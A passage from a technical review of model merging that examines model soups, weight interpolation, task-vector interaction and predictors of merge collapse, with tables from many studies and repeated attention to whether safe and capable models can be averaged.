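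Matching also helps little in the most common kind of merge, between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Both start with their hidden units in the same order, and fine-tuning seldom changes the weights enough to disrupt that correspondence. If a safe model and a capable model with a shared base merge badly, mismatched units are probably not the cause.

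## Model soups: averaging models that share a starting point

Two models fine-tuned from the same base already have their hidden units in matching order, but that doesn't guarantee that they average well. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) write in *Deep Model Merging* that plain averaging destroys information from the parent models, "barring certain exceptions". One of these exceptions is model soups, which average several fine-tuned versions of one base model.

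### The 2022 experiments

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. They worked mainly with three image models, fine-tuning CLIP 72 times, ALIGN 12 times and ViT-G 58 times on ImageNet. A uniform soup averages every version, and a greedy soup averages a selection. The table gives their accuracy for CLIP. The last column averages accuracy over five test sets whose images differ from ImageNet's, including one of sketches.

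| Method | ImageNet | Five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup (all 72 models) | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 selected models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

On ImageNet, the greedy soup beat the best single model by 0.65 points and came close to the output ensemble. An ensemble that also selected its members greedily did better still on ImageNet but worse than the soup on the other test sets. For ViT-G, the greedy soup reached 90.94%, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on held-out data.

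The uniform soup averages all 72 models without selecting among them, so it is the better test of the second premise, that the points between two good models are worse than both. On ImageNet it was worse than the best model but better than the other 71. If the models had been on separate peaks with deep valleys between them, their average would have been far worse.

Wortsman and colleagues found a barrier between some pairs of models, mainly those trained with high learning rates, which make each training step larger and move the weights further from the base model. The uniform soup beat the best single model only when all its members were accurate, as they were with ALIGN.

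The gains were smaller for text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and T5, 32 times on each of four classification tasks. BERT's greedy soups gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two of the tasks and nothing on the other two, while T5's gained a little on all four.

### The greedy recipe and its selection effect

The greedy recipe works as follows:

1. Measure each fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out data. (Wortsman and colleagues set aside about 2% of ImageNet's training images for this.)
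2. Sort the models from best to worst, and start the soup with the best one.
3. Average the soup's current members together with the next model on the list, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

This kept 5 of the 72 CLIP models, 5 of the 12 ALIGN models and 14 of the 58 ViT-G models.

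The greedy recipe starts with the best single model and adds another only if the score on held-out data does not drop, so the soup cannot score below the best single model on that data. If every average had scored worse, the recipe would have returned the best model unchanged, and the result would have looked like a tie rather than a failure. The success of greedy soups therefore shows that some averages work, not that all do. The gains are real, because Wortsman and colleagues measured them on separate test images. A model can also be rejected because it is weak, even if no barrier separates it from the soup.

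The guarantee covers only the score used for selection. A greedy soup chosen for coding accuracy could include a model that improves coding but weakens refusals. A developer could instead require that neither score drops at any step. But with one safe parent and one capable parent, there is only one plain average to try, and if it fails, the method returns one of the parents.

### Averaging public fine-tunings of language models

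The models in these soups had all been trained on the same task. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested a much more varied group. It used twelve public fine-tuned versions, made for many different purposes, of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). For each base model, it merged fifteen random selections of each size (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models), and then all twelve.

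They compared six methods. Task arithmetic, which adds task vectors, and TIES were described earlier. Model Stock pulls the average back towards the base model, more strongly when the fine-tuned models differ more from one another. The other three work on the main directions of change within each layer. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each task vector and makes them perpendicular to one another, Iso-C gives all directions in the combined task vector equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to the base model, in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

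| Method | 2 merged | 4 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

A single fine-tuned model scored on average 1.11 points lower than its base model. Combining these mostly harmful changes through task arithmetic produced a small gain, and every selection of six or more models tested beat the base.

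In this study, "task arithmetic" was plain weight averaging, because the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number and the researchers set λ to 1. The best simple method was therefore a uniform soup of models trained for different purposes, which is further evidence against a general version of the second premise.

The soup may have done well partly because it stayed close to the base model. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. If n perpendicular vectors have the same length, their average is 1/√n times that length and their sum is √n times that length. For twelve models, the average is 0.29 times as long as each vector and the sum is 3.5 times as long. Accuracy barely changed as λ varied from 0.1 to 1.9, but it fell quickly with rising λ when the task vectors were summed instead of averaged. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved much further from the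 base than plain averaging did, and lost accuracy.

The study also reports that merged models usually beat the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four base models. That comparison is unreliable, because the same table shows 75% of the individual fine-tuned Qwen3 4B models beating the supposedly best one, which is impossible. The negative result for Llama 3.1 8B is more reliable. No merge of four or more models beat the fine-tuned model chosen as the best, and if that choice was wrong, the true best would have been even harder to beat.

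The Llama 3.2 3B group included both a safety fine-tuning and an "abliterated" model, which someone had edited to stop it refusing requests. Merging all twelve models raised general accuracy by 0.89 points. The sixteen benchmarks don't cover refusals, and nobody tested separately whether the merged model still refused harmful requests.

A smaller experiment in the study merged specialists in clearly separate subjects, three in mathematics and three in medicine, for both sizes of Qwen3. With plain averaging, the merge of all six did about as well on each subject as a merge of only that subject's three specialists, so adding a second subject did little harm. But the comparison is between two merges, so it doesn't show how much of a single specialist's skill survived.

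### Between an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model

Some companies release two versions of a language model, one that answers directly and one that first writes out a long chain of reasoning. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) expected such pairs to be hard to average. They measured the distance between the two versions' weights as a percentage of the length of the direct model's weight vector, and found 7.9% for Qwen3 4B and 3.8% for Qwen3 30B, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs that earlier researchers had merged successfully.

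They found no collapse anywhere on the straight line between the versions. Some mixtures beat the reasoning model on mathematics with shorter outputs. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* tested the same Qwen3 4B pair, as well as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the share of answers that used explicit reasoning in brackets.

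| Weight on the reasoning model | Qwen3 4B pair | Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 (0%) | 34.6 (0%) |
| 0.3 | 81.0 (0%) | 52.0 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 85.3 (64%) | 57.6 (18%) |
| 0.7 | 89.9 (100%) | 66.2 (79%) |
| 1 | 88.2 (100%) | 67.3 (100%) |

No mixture in the table is worse than both parents. In the right-hand column, one parent is the other's base model, so those mixtures only scale a single task vector up or down and don't test whether two fine-tunings interfere.

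The behaviour switches abruptly even though accuracy changes fairly smoothly. Lan and colleagues tested mixing coefficients between 0.6 and 0.7 in steps of 0.01. For the 30B model, most of the gain on one mathematics competition came between 0.60 and 0.63, while the gain on a harder one began only around 0.69. A small change in the coefficient can therefore determine whether a merged model has a skill, even without a loss barrier. Lan and colleagues suggest that mixing approximates stopping partway through the training that would turn the direct model into the reasoning one. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis and that Qwen's developers did not train the models that way.

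Some ways of mixing the two models' weights fail. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random half of the weight differences and doubled the rest, as DARE does, the model lost nearly all its language ability. Copying only the most-changed weights from the reasoning model, a method closer to crossover, still gave a working model, so the doubling may have done more damage than the mixing. Even the good mixtures sometimes combined the two answer formats or left stray reasoning markers in the text, which lowered their creative writing scores.

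*ThinkSwitch* (2026) applies the method by training a new skill into the direct version and then interpolating to transfer it to the reasoning version.

### Models that score alike but use different cues

Models that share a starting point can still have a barrier between them, as the BERT models with different random seeds did. Juneja and colleagues traced those barriers to the cues the models had learned to use.

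One of the tasks Juneja and colleagues studied was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get the right answer by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. To catch this, they used a diagnostic set called HANS, with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". They took the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. The straight lines between models in the same group had no large loss barrier, but those between models in different groups often did. They measured the loss on ordinary test sentences, where both groups did well.

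They also grouped the models using only the barriers. One group relied on words regardless of their order, and the other used sentence structure. A model's group predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Models trained on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, also fell into two groups. Weight matching left every hidden unit in place, so the numbering of the units probably didn't cause the barriers. But the groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary test scores, so the cues may not fully explain the barriers.

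These barriers might also explain why soups of text classifiers gained so little, since some averages could have combined models from both groups.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with the box's position revealing the correct class. Models trained with the box learned to rely on it, and models trained without it learned to recognise the objects. The straight line between the two kinds of model had a barrier even after the researchers matched their hidden units, although they found a curved path without one.

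They then tried to remove the reliance on the box by fine-tuning on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table gives accuracy for models whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the images. It compares fine-tuning at a low learning rate with a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights and trains the model to represent images the same way with or without boxes.

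| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| Box in the correct position | 98.7 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 17.5 | 73.4 |
| Object replaced, box unchanged | 90.1 | 8.75 |

In the last row, a high score means that the model relies on the box instead of the object. Ordinary fine-tuning gave good results on clean photographs but left the old shortcut in place. In related tests, models fine-tuned at low or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the same cue. Keeping fine-tuned models close to the base helps them average well, but it may therefore also leave unwanted behaviour intact.

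Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained models must rely on different cues if there is a barrier between them that no symmetry can remove. They do not claim the reverse, so a low barrier does not prove that two models use the same cues. A measured barrier is also weak evidence of different cues, because matching algorithms can miss a good numbering and ordinary-width networks often keep a barrier even when they train on the same data. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, can also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a case in which two optimisers lead to solutions on opposite sides of a barrier.

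No published study appears to have repeated either cue experiment on a current large language model. The Qwen3 results at least show that two models can approach problems very differently without a barrier between them.

### Why near-copies are an easy case

Model soups show that the second premise isn't true of all pairs of good models, but the BERT results show that it can still be true of some pairs that share a starting point. Neither result settles the third premise, that it is true of a safe model and a capable model.

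A simple calculation shows why averaging helps near-copies. Suppose the loss on a task is the squared distance from its ideal weights, and n fine-tuned models each lie a distance of 1 from that ideal, in mutually perpendicular directions. Each model has a loss of 1, but their average has a loss of 1/n, because averaging preserves what the models share and shrinks their errors. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding that averaging tended to help more when the two task vectors were closer to perpendicular.

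Now suppose two parents are trained on different tasks. The ideal weights for each task are at a distance of 1 from the base, in perpendicular directions, and each parent reaches its own ideal exactly.

| Model | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 |
| Parent trained on task 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Parent trained on task 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the parents | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both losses are convex, so there is no barrier, but the average keeps only half of each specialist's improvement over the base. Averaging shrinks the useful changes here, rather than mostly shrinking errors as it does in a soup.

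The models in an ordinary soup are also trained on the same labels, so training pushes them toward the same answers. Experiments on such similar models therefore can't show what happens when a safety model and a helpfulness model that give conflicting answers are averaged.

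## Measuring the interaction between two fine-tuned changes

Researchers often blame "interference" when two models fine-tuned for different tasks merge badly, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Crisostomi notes that the word has no established formal definition in model merging. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference by how much the task vectors vary, so two identical vectors have none. The formula for epistasis measures interference more directly because it compares the models' behavior.

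### The interaction term

Let W₀ be the base model's weights, A and B two task vectors, and f anything that one can measure about a model, such as its loss or one of its outputs. The interaction term is

e = f(W₀ + A + B) − f(W₀ + A) − f(W₀ + B) + f(W₀)

This is the biological formula with task vectors in place of mutations. The four models are the merge, the two parents and the base, so a developer who has them can measure e exactly. In the two-weight network, their outputs were 9, 3, 3 and 1, so e = 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. Using squared errors instead of outputs, e = 36 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 40.

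An approximation shows what the size of e depends on. For a small change d in the weights,

f(W₀ + d) ≈ f(W₀) + g′d + ½d′Hd

where the slope g and the second-derivative matrix H are now those of f at the base model. Substitute A + B, A and B for d in turn. The slope terms cancel, and so do ½A′HA and ½B′HB, which leaves

e ≈ A′HB

The interaction is small if the task vectors are short or the curvature is low. Halving both vectors cuts it to a quarter. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that a training method that lowers the highest curvature also brings the loss between two fine-tuned models closer to a straight line.

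The term is also small if A and B change weights that have little influence on each other's effects. Perpendicular vectors can still interact. In the two-weight network, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2) interact because the network multiplies its two weights.

The interaction can help or harm. *DisTaC* (2025), which similarly expands the loss around the base model, finds that the cross-term between two task vectors can be positive or negative.

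The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) bounds this error by assuming a limit on how fast the curvature changes, but the error can still be large for long steps. In the two-weight network with squared error, A′HB is −8, which indicates a helpful interaction, but the true value is +40, which is harmful. If each fine-tuning raises its weight by 0.1 instead of 2, the formula gives −0.02 and the true value is −0.016.

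### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, described the ideal case for adding task vectors. Suppose that each task has its own set of inputs and that these sets do not overlap. A model is weight disentangled if the merge gives

- the same output as W₀ + A on inputs from A's task
- the same output as W₀ + B on inputs from B's task
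- the same output as W₀ on all other inputs

and if this remains true when the vectors are rescaled within some range.

Under weight disentanglement, the interaction term e is zero for every output. B also cannot change the answers on A's task at all, whereas e = 0 alone would let B change them by the same amount with or without A. Weight disentanglement therefore excludes pleiotropy between tasks as well as epistasis. It does not apply to a safety model and a helpfulness model that answer the same requests differently, because their inputs overlap.

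Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often a merged CLIP image model's prediction differed from that of the model with only the relevant task vector added. Differences were rare near the base model but became more common when the task vectors' coefficients exceeded 1.

One explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly with them, which would make e zero. To test this, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the base model. They also fine-tuned the linear approximation directly. The table gives results for merges of eight tasks with the CLIP model ViT-B/32.

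| Version | Accuracy of the merge | Share of single-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Linear approximation, same task vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Linear version, fine-tuned directly | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The drop from 71.4% to 57.1% shows that the ordinary merge depends on effects that the linear approximation leaves out. The merges in the last two rows still lost 15% to 18% of their single-task accuracy, even though a linear model's outputs add up exactly and its task vectors therefore cannot interact. Each vector may have changed the answers on the other tasks' inputs, or the tuned coefficient may have weakened each vector's effect.

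Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the single-task models averaged 48.5% but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as guessing. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves a sufficient condition for disentanglement and gives a training method that promotes disentanglement by keeping weight vectors perpendicular.

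### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from one base on different tasks. They then compared the merged model's activations in each layer with the average of the two fine-tuned models' activations. The two had almost the same direction and size. They call this cross-task linearity, and found it in small image classifiers, vision transformers and the language model T5.

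It implies a small interaction term if the model's internal values also change linearly from the base to W₀ + 2A and from the base to W₀ + 2B. W₀ + A + B is the midpoint between W₀ + 2A and W₀ + 2B, so its internal values should be close to the average of theirs. Under the linearity assumption, the four terms of e then nearly cancel. This gives the additive part of weight disentanglement, but one task vector can still change the model's behavior on the other task's inputs.

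Zhou and colleagues also proved that the departure from linearity is at most

½α(1 − α) × curvature × (distance between the parents)²

plus smaller terms. In their experiments on image classifiers, longer pre-training made the models more linear, while the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. They left a thorough study of large language models to future work.

### Interaction across six tasks

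Two studies from August 2026 measured the interaction in larger language models. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, code, general instructions, safety, summarisation and translation, with three random seeds for each task. They mostly used LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a small set of added weights. They rescaled the task vectors to equal length and measured each pair as follows:

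1. Build the merge W₀ + αA + βB for 36 combinations of α and β between 0.2 and 1.2.
2. Give it a prompt and record its scores for every possible next token.
3. Predict these scores without interaction, by adding the scores of the model with αA alone and the model with βB alone, then subtracting the base model's.
4. Convert the real and predicted scores into probabilities, and measure how far apart they are. (The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when they are identical.)
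5. Divide the average distance by the average distance between the merged model and the base.

The result is an interaction ratio, which compares the interaction with everything that merging changed. The table gives ratios for the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
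| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

On code and instruction prompts, the code and safety vectors interact more than the code and mathematics vectors do. They also interact more on safety prompts, though that gap could be due to chance, but not on mathematics prompts. The gaps on code and instruction prompts also appeared in a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in a smaller model with all its weights fine-tuned.

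Before training the summarisation and translation models, Zhu and colleagues also predicted which new pairs would interact most. All eight comparisons between a "high" and a "low" pair came out as predicted when averaged over prompt types, but only three did on mathematics prompts alone. The averaged result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the pairs shared models and the design could not have produced a p-value below 0.083.

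Another failed prediction was that two task vectors trained on the same task with different seeds would interact very little. Their ratio averaged 9.3% on code prompts, slightly higher than for the code and safety pair, while a random vector of the same length had a ratio of at most 0.5%. Adding two similar vectors roughly doubles a single change, so any curvature in that direction counts as interaction. A high ratio therefore does not show that two tasks conflict.

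### How the prompt format changes the result

Zhu and colleagues next gave the same models the same 60 public code prompts in three formats. Each figure below is the gap between the code-and-safety merge's ratio and the code-and-mathematics merge's ratio.

| Format | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 6.9 |
| Instruction template used in fine-tuning | 0.3 |
| Qwen's own chat template, not used in fine-tuning | 12.5 |

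They had predicted that the chat template would also shrink the gap, but it widened it. The format the models were fine-tuned on, rather than formatting in general, seems to hide the gap.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator. The instruction template activates what both fine-tunings learned, which increased the merged model's difference from the base about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The interaction itself did not shrink. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect, but a meaningless prefix of the same length did not consistently lower the ratio.

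A merge can therefore appear free of conflict in its training format but not on raw prompts, even though the absolute interaction is at least as large in the training format. An overseer who tests only in that format could miss the conflict, but it is unclear how much that would matter for behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues ran the models' code, the gap was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and about zero on another. They did not test whether any merged model refused harmful requests.

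### Erasing the interaction inside a merged model

The second study's main question was whether the interaction causes merged models to fail. Zhu ran a prompt through the base model, the two parents and the merge, and calculated the interaction term for the hidden state h (the numbers in the residual stream) at the last token of the prompt:

I = h(merge) − h(A alone) − h(B alone) + h(base)

Subtracting I from the merged model's hidden state gives the state it would have had if the effects of A and B had simply added together. The model then finishes its calculation from that state.

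Any change to a hidden state might affect the output, so Zhu also tested control changes of the same size in other directions. These directions were either random or calculated from the wrong pair of tasks, with the wrong signs, or from a different prompt. For the code-and-safety merge on code prompts, erasing I removed about 19% of the interaction in the output, averaged over five layers, while every control increased the interaction. Erasing I in an early layer had almost no effect, because later layers rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original size. Erasing it at layer 25 of 28 removed 56% of the interaction in the output.

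These measurements need care because the interaction, I, is a small difference between large numbers. In one layer-by-layer estimate, 75% to 90% of the apparent interaction was rounding error, so Zhu ran the erasure experiments at higher numerical precision. The study also confirmed cross-task linearity, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 for every pair of tasks. Because every pair scored so high, this measure could not explain why some pairs interacted about twice as much as others.

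Removing the interaction did not make the two-task merges behave more like their parent models. Two attempts used tests too crude to tell the models apart, and a third, with a more sensitive test, found no improvement. There was little to improve because merging two tasks at a coefficient of 1 did almost no damage.

### Repair tests on collapsed merges

Zhu therefore repeated the experiment on two merges that had collapsed. One added six task vectors, each multiplied by 1.5, to the 1.5-billion-weight model. Its code scores in three runs were 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67, compared with about 0.9 for the code model alone. The other added three task vectors, each multiplied by 2, to the 7-billion-weight model.

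| Merge | What was erased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | I once, at layer 14, 20 or 25 | Average recovery of −12%, −87% or 0% of the lost code score |
| Six tasks | I at every token, in up to three late layers at once | Code scores of 0.25 to 0.39 |
| Three tasks | I once, at layer 14 or 25 | Recovery of at most 4% |

Zhu had estimated a 35% chance that repair would work in the first test, where the threshold for success was 25% recovery, and a 25% chance in the later ones. All the repair tests failed. In the second row, the model worked from hidden states with no interaction between the six vectors but was still broken.

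At layer 25, removing anywhere from 10% to 100% of I left the loss nearly unchanged. This suggests that removal wasn't doing some good and an equal amount of damage. Damage from pushing the hidden state off course should shrink with the square of the change, so a benefit would be visible when only a little of I is removed. Doubling I was very harmful in the six-task merge, where it cut one run's code score from 0.40 to zero, but much less harmful in the three-task merge.

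Two results don't fit this pattern. Removing a quarter of I at every token raised the code score in all three six-task runs, though only slightly in one, and worsened the loss on the code model's own answers. Zhu has no explanation for this result. Erasing I once at layer 8 recovered about 30% of the lost score in two runs and lowered the score in the third. Zhu had excluded layer 8 from the main test in advance, expecting later layers to rebuild I.

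The study attributes collapse to the displacements, the changes that each task vector makes to the hidden states on its own. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average loss on code fell from 30.2% at a coefficient of 2 to 14.7% at 1.5 and 10.5% at 1. This trend is consistent with the study's conclusion, but a lower coefficient also shrinks the interaction, so the trend cannot show which one causes collapse. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence from the failed repairs.

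The interaction ratio was also a poor indicator of which merging method worked. In the six-task setting, TIES had a code score of 0.84 and a ratio of 0.93, while plain addition had a code score of 0.42 and a ratio of 0.64. The ratios became almost equal when Zhu compared all the methods with the same additive prediction, but the scores still differed widely.

### What this means for the epistasis account

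These experiments are good evidence that interaction between the task vectors did not cause the collapse in either setting. For the six-task merge, the interaction I includes everything beyond the sum of the single-task effects, so the result also covers interactions among three or more vectors.

The test scores can still show epistasis. Suppose each of six task vectors raises some hidden value by 1, and the model writes working code only while that value stays below 4. Each vector is harmless alone, but all six together break the model. The interaction term is zero for the hidden value but not for the score. Sherlock and Petrov explained the yeast mutations in much the same way.

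Changes to different weights within one task vector may also interact. A task vector changes many weights at once, but the formula for e treats them as a single change. The terms that cancelled in the derivation, ½A′HA and ½B′HB, contain the interactions within each vector. They grow with the square of the coefficient, so they could cause much of the damage at coefficients of 1.5 or 2. Erasing I doesn't remove them, because the models with A alone and B alone already include them.

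The first premise of the argument against merging, that the effect of a change depends on the other weights, therefore still holds. The fourth premise, that no step requiring little computation avoids the problem, is weaker, because lowering the coefficient takes almost no computation and removed about two-thirds of the average loss on code in the 7-billion-weight model.

The repair tests cover only Qwen2.5 models with LoRA fine-tuning, and only one of the three runs at 7 billion weights met Zhu's threshold for collapse. The coefficients were also unusually large. Plain averaging of six models multiplies each task vector by 1/6, a ninth of the coefficient used in the six-task merge, so a failure under plain averaging could have a different cause.

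## Which pairs of models fail to merge, and what predicts it

Zhu's failed repairs suggest that interaction between task vectors did not cause those collapses. Experiments support three other explanations: the changes to the weights may be too large, the parent models may represent the same input differently internally, or they may give different answers to the same question.

The studies behind these explanations use different baselines. A merged model that only matches its base model counts as harmless in one study, but would count as a failure in the studies that compare it with its specialist parents.

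### The size of the changes

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* covers 22 merges from four model families. It calls a merge destructive if the merged model averages more than 10 points below the base model on six general benchmarks, or if its perplexity exceeds 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen scored at most one point below the base model.

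The study's predictor starts from how much the parents disagree about each weight. The researchers scale the K task vectors to the same length and calculate, for each weight,

I = mean of the squared changes − square of the mean change

I is the variance of the parents' changes to a weight, which is the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change. If two parents change a weight by 3 and 1, I is 5 − 4 = 1. If they change it by 3 and −3, I is 9 − 0 = 9.

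The next step assumes that each change is a shared signal plus independent noise with variance v. The average of K changes then has noise with variance v/K, and multiplying the average by a coefficient c multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by c. Replacing v with I, averaged over the weights, gives

score = c√(I/K)

This treats disagreement as noise, but a difference between a mathematics model and a code model may reflect knowledge that only one of them has. The researchers usually set c to 1/K, so their merges of two models move only half as far from the base as a plain average would. They also merged only the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers at their base values.

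They measured nine merges, set a score threshold of 0.0019 to separate the harmless ones from the destructive ones, and then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been right nine times, so the score improved on that by identifying three destructive merges in advance. Across all 22 merges, it flagged five of the seven destructive ones and none of the harmless ones. Four of those five involved a version of Qwen's coding model, so they are not five independent successes.

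The table shows two of the merges it flagged, the two collapses it missed, and one harmless merge.

| Merge | Score × 1,000 (threshold 1.9) | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics + code, 7B | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics + finance, 7B | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Code + its instruction-tuned version, 7B | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
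| Six public specialists, 7B | 0.005 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

The variance doesn't capture every cause of failure. In the fourth row, the two coding models have nearly the same task vector, so their score is low. Averaging the two vectors and halving the result gives roughly the point halfway between the base and a single coding model. The merge still collapsed, and disagreement between the parents can't explain why.

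The researchers avoided this mistake by replacing the variance in the formula with the mean squared change, a simpler measure of size. The new score separated the destructive outcomes from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and the lowest destructive score was 21 times the highest harmless one. The variance probably predicts collapse mainly because large changes tend to have a large variance.

Sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, tended to be lower in destructive merges than in others, so high conflict did not predict failure. In one series, the share of the variance from opposing signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70 as the number of merged models went from two to eight, but every merged model scored within a point of the base model.

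The researchers also deliberately caused a collapse. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score (× 1,000) was 0.70 and the merge was harmless, at 55.4 against 56.1 for the base model. Training for about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate raised the score to 5.19, and the merge fell to 35.8, although both specialists had become better at predicting text in their own domains. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated pairs, but the higher learning rate may have changed more than the size of the task vectors.

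The mathematics and code pair gives the second premise, that the points between two good models are worse than both, its best support so far among models with a shared base. The parents average 61.5 and 64.8 on the six benchmarks. With c = 1, which applies the full average, the merged model scores 28.8. (It isn't exactly on the line between the parents, because its attention layers come from the base.)

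A smaller coefficient prevents the collapse: the merged model scores 63.4 at c = 0.3. But on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, none of the five merging methods scored above 32.6 at any coefficient from 0.3 to 1, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics parent and 38.2 for the base. For this pair, steps that need little computation prevented the collapse in general ability but did not preserve mathematical ability, which gives some support to the fourth premise.

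The study's repair method, PRISM, has the same limitation. It averages the task vectors, sets 99.9% of the entries to zero and shrinks the rest, leaving an update with 2.2% of the original length. The repaired model scores 67.8 on average, close to the base model's 68.0. Scaling the whole average down to the same length gives 68.1, so most of the recovery comes from returning to the base. PRISM did slightly better than the base on coding tests.

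Size also doesn't indicate which weights change. In *PACT*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a task depends on but that fine-tuning for it had hardly changed. Such weights are nearly absent from the task vector, so a merging method has no basis for protecting them from another task's changes. In image classifiers, they selected those that fine-tuning for a second task had changed unusually strongly, which were under 2% of all weights. Resetting only these to their base values in the merged model raised accuracy on the first task by 0.7 to 2.3 points in five example pairs.

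One task vector causes this damage to the base model whether or not the other is present. This fits Zhu's conclusion that the displacements caused by each task vector, not their interaction, break merged models.

### Incompatible hidden states

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue that some tasks are incompatible regardless of the merging method. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, then used five methods to merge the eight versions of each base model. They compared each merged model's performance on a task with that of the version fine-tuned for it. The table gives some of the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B.

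| Task | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| WNLI (does a sentence follow, given what a pronoun refers to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Losses differed significantly between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not between methods (p = 0.58), and the pattern was similar in 25 random groups of eight public LoRA models. This is only weak evidence that methods perform alike, because plain averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP gave almost the same results for most of the models. The choice of method can matter, since DARE lost 63% of the specialists' accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 17% for plain averaging.

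WNLI has only two possible answers, so a merged model that had forgotten the task should score about 50%. But the plain average of the 14-billion-weight models scored only 12.7%, so reversing all its answers would have given 87%. One possible reason is that the standard GLUE files use the label 1 for "follows" in WNLI but 0 in RTE and another of the tasks. If the specialists learned these labels, the merged model may have applied the wrong convention to WNLI. The collapse would then come from conflicting labels rather than from different ways of representing language.

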